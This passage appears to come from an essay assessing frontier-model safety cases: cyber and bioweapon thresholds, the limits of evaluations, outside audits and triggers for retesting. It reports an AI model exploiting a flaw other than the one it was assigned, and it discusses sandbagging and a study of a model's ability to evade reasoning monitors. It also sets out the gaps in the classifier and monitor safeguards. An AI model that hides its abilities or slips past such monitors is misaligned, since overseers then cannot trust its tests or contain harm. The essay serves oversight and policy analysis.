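| Outside tests by Irregular, a security company | 86 of 226 challenges solved, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol | No successful attack on a fully hardened target |

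Contamination affected Astra's results on ExploitBench. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one. The attacks on the browser and the operating system are stronger evidence because they required previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's experts supervised the attacks but could not suggest ideas, which matters because the threshold requires a model to work without human intervention.

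Irregular's result makes the finding less clear-cut, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems and Irregular saw no success on fully hardened ones. Perhaps Irregular used a stricter definition of hardened, or OpenAI's set-up, with up to 64 copies of the model working together, drew out more ability. Either way, OpenAI's decision was the cautious one, since calling the model Critical too early would cause some delay and inconvenience, while doing so too late could allow serious attacks.

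Misuse is one of two dangers OpenAI's safeguards address. To prevent it, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of deliberately deceptive cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In higher-risk uses, classifiers read Astra's activations and pause its answer if it seems about to produce something harmful, while another check decides whether to block it. Another model compares answers with a list of prohibited kinds of help. These monitors look for known categories of harm, so an attack that fits none of them could still get through.

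Another monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation to contain harm that Astra might start by itself. OpenAI applied this monitor to all outside use of Astra with tools. It runs while the agent is acting, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. For some requests from other companies' software, it can send a warning but can't stop the work automatically.

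The limits on access apply mainly to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, since OpenAI calls it the most capable model it has ever broadly deployed. At first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Vetted defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, ordinary Astra completed 2.4% of requests for programs that demonstrate a security flaw, and the Daybreak version completed 92%. The restrictions therefore withhold a real ability, so the safety case depends partly on checking who receives the Daybreak version.

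### How Anthropic decides between two weapons levels

Anthropic has placed several recent Claude models, including Claude Opus 5, between its two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 (known weapons) and CB-2 (new ones). Anthropic says it later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 too and gave it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Opus 5.

For the lower level, Anthropic accepts that it can't show the model is incapable, and it adds safeguards. For the higher level, it still argues that the model falls short, partly by comparing it with earlier models. It made the same kind of argument about AI research, placing Claude Sonnet 5 below the threshold because Claude Mythos 5 did better on every automated test.

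The comparison with Mythos 5 is less reliable for CB-2, because Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 much less clear than those on previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The same doubt applies to any later model that Anthropic clears by comparison with Mythos 5.

The comparison also has to be about the dangerous ability itself. thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model matches or beats Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on many tests. It is weak in cyberattack and biological threats partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training, which someone who obtained the weights could supply. Opus 5 is also faster than Fable 5 and costs half as much, so an attacker could afford more attempts even if the two were equally capable.

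Anthropic is more cautious in its safeguards than in its classifications. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that the company added protections for both weapons levels when it released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although it judged that neither model had reached CB-2. The post proposes warning levels between the thresholds, triggered by partial evidence that the company specifies in advance. These would suit the CB-2 decision well because safeguards would follow from a rule instead of the company's discretion, and outsiders could see when the company had changed its mind.

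### How much the tests can bear

Barnett and Thiergart think developers should not rely mainly on evaluations to ensure safety. They cite GPT-4 Turbo to show that a failed test sets no upper limit on a model's abilities. The model exploited 5% of memory flaws of a common type in one test, but 71% with a better scaffold and 100% with several attempts.

They also doubt that testing the separate skills behind an attack is enough. A model that narrowly fails at each skill might pick up what it lacks from material in its prompt. Fine-tuning can't show whether a model has an ability that goes beyond what people know how to do. For instance, there are no correct examples to train on for a type of security flaw that nobody has discovered.

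Barnett and Thiergart's objection is narrower for human misuse, where testers only have to outdo the attackers. Even in that case, they doubt that testers could match a capable government or that developers could keep the weights safe from one. For a model that acts on its own, testers would have to match the model's own use of its abilities, and nobody knows how to check whether they have.

Developers can reply that they don't rely on any one test. Automated tests allow a quick comparison with earlier models, and experts can try real targets and notice mistakes that a fixed test would miss. A sudden leap to catastrophic ability is also less likely, though not impossible, if a model is only slightly better than one that people have used for months without disaster.

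Combining different kinds of evidence makes a good argument when they fail for different reasons. But sandbagging could mislead automated tests and experts at the same time, and relying on continuity with earlier models can carry forward an old mistake. The combination seems adequate for ruling out that a model could help unskilled criminals when several methods agree by a wide margin. It is much weaker for a model that is close to a threshold, more capable than all its predecessors, or possibly hiding its abilities.

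A separate complaint is that companies don't explain their conclusions. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Stein-Perlman examined reports published by mid-2025. OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI placed it below the High threshold without explaining why. OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70% of professional-level hacking exercises, but OpenAI didn't say what score would have indicated danger. Astra's biology results answer part of this criticism by giving a threshold for each test, though how those thresholds relate to real attacks is still a matter of judgement.

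In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi thought that Anthropic was right to release that model under its existing protections, but that its process was "breaking down" and not on track to reach the right answer reliably for Opus 5. Other evidence, such as outside measurements or the model's similarity to its predecessors, can make a conclusion likely even if the company's tests barely support it. But a process that gives the right answer while models are clearly below a threshold may fail when a model comes close to it.

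### Who checks the case

A company that wants to release a model has a reason to interpret doubtful evidence in its own favor, so someone else should check its safety case. Outsiders tested several parts of Astra's safety case. Irregular examined the model's cyber abilities, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested its knowledge of biology and its safeguards.

AISI studied whether Astra could evade monitors. When told to control the form or content of its written reasoning, Astra complied in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also estimated that Astra could solve maths problems about 31 minutes long without writing out any reasoning, up from 3.6 minutes. AISI had limited time and couldn't complete tests in which Astra worked as an agent, so it made no claim about whether Astra would evade monitors in practice, which is what the safety case depends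 on.

Outside checks can also leave out an entire category of risk. Anthropic reports that METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's own assessment, but it has disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks.

Readers also need to know who the testers were. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and the level and type of access they had. It proposes a standard form that states each main claim and its justification. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares companies' reports with a reporting standard called STREAM, and also recommends more openness where reporting is still limited. A standard form can't make a test valid, but it would show readers whether the testers were independent, how long they worked, and whether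 the model's safeguards were on.

The law is starting to require outside checks. The European Union's code of practice calls for developers to give independent testers appropriate access, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Annual audits are too infrequent to establish whether a particular model is safe to release. OpenAI, for example, released Astra on September 3 and two more GPT-6 models on September 22. Auditors could do more good by checking whether the company set its thresholds before testing, gave testers enough time, followed up on alerts and acted when a model crossed a threshold. A model near a threshold still needs an outside assessment before release.

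### When to test again

A safety case applies to a particular model with particular tools, users and safeguards. The developer should therefore write down in advance which changes will require new tests:

- **New tools or a new scaffold.** On September 29, OpenAI added a section to the Astra card on "dots", agents that run all the time and use Astra. A model that fails at a long attack in one session might succeed if it can keep working for weeks.
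- **Further training.** This includes fine-tuning by customers, which could restore an ability that the developer avoided teaching.
- **Wider or cheaper access.** More users can find more ways to misuse a model, and a lower price buys more attempts. If somebody steals the weights, most safeguards stop working, and a new test can only show how serious the loss is.
- **A better result from outside.** If another team gets a much higher score from the same model, the original elicitation was inadequate.
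- **A faulty test.** In September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test after finding a mistake in the set-up. A similar mistake in a test of dangerous ability could reverse a release decision.
- **An incident.** Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from its models' own behaviour from "very low" to "low" after reporting incidents in its cyber evaluations.
- **An unexplained cluster of alerts.** A group of similar alerts may point to a use that no test covered.

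The developer can set a number for the last trigger. Suppose a detector raises ten alerts a day about one tool on average, and the alerts are independent. Twenty or more would occur by chance on about one day in 290, so a trigger at 20 would cause roughly one unnecessary investigation a year. Real alerts often arrive in bursts, because one user may cause several, so the developer should check this estimate against past records or count users instead of alerts.

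If reviewers can't explain the cluster, the developer should build a test based on it. Suppose the alerts come from people who use the assistant to study the login systems of small hospitals. The testers can build practice versions of those systems, give the model the same tool and see how far it gets. Until the results are in, the developer can disable the tool for the accounts involved. If the model breaks in, the old practice networks no longer represent the threat, and the developer has to withdraw the inability argument even if the original score hasn't changed.
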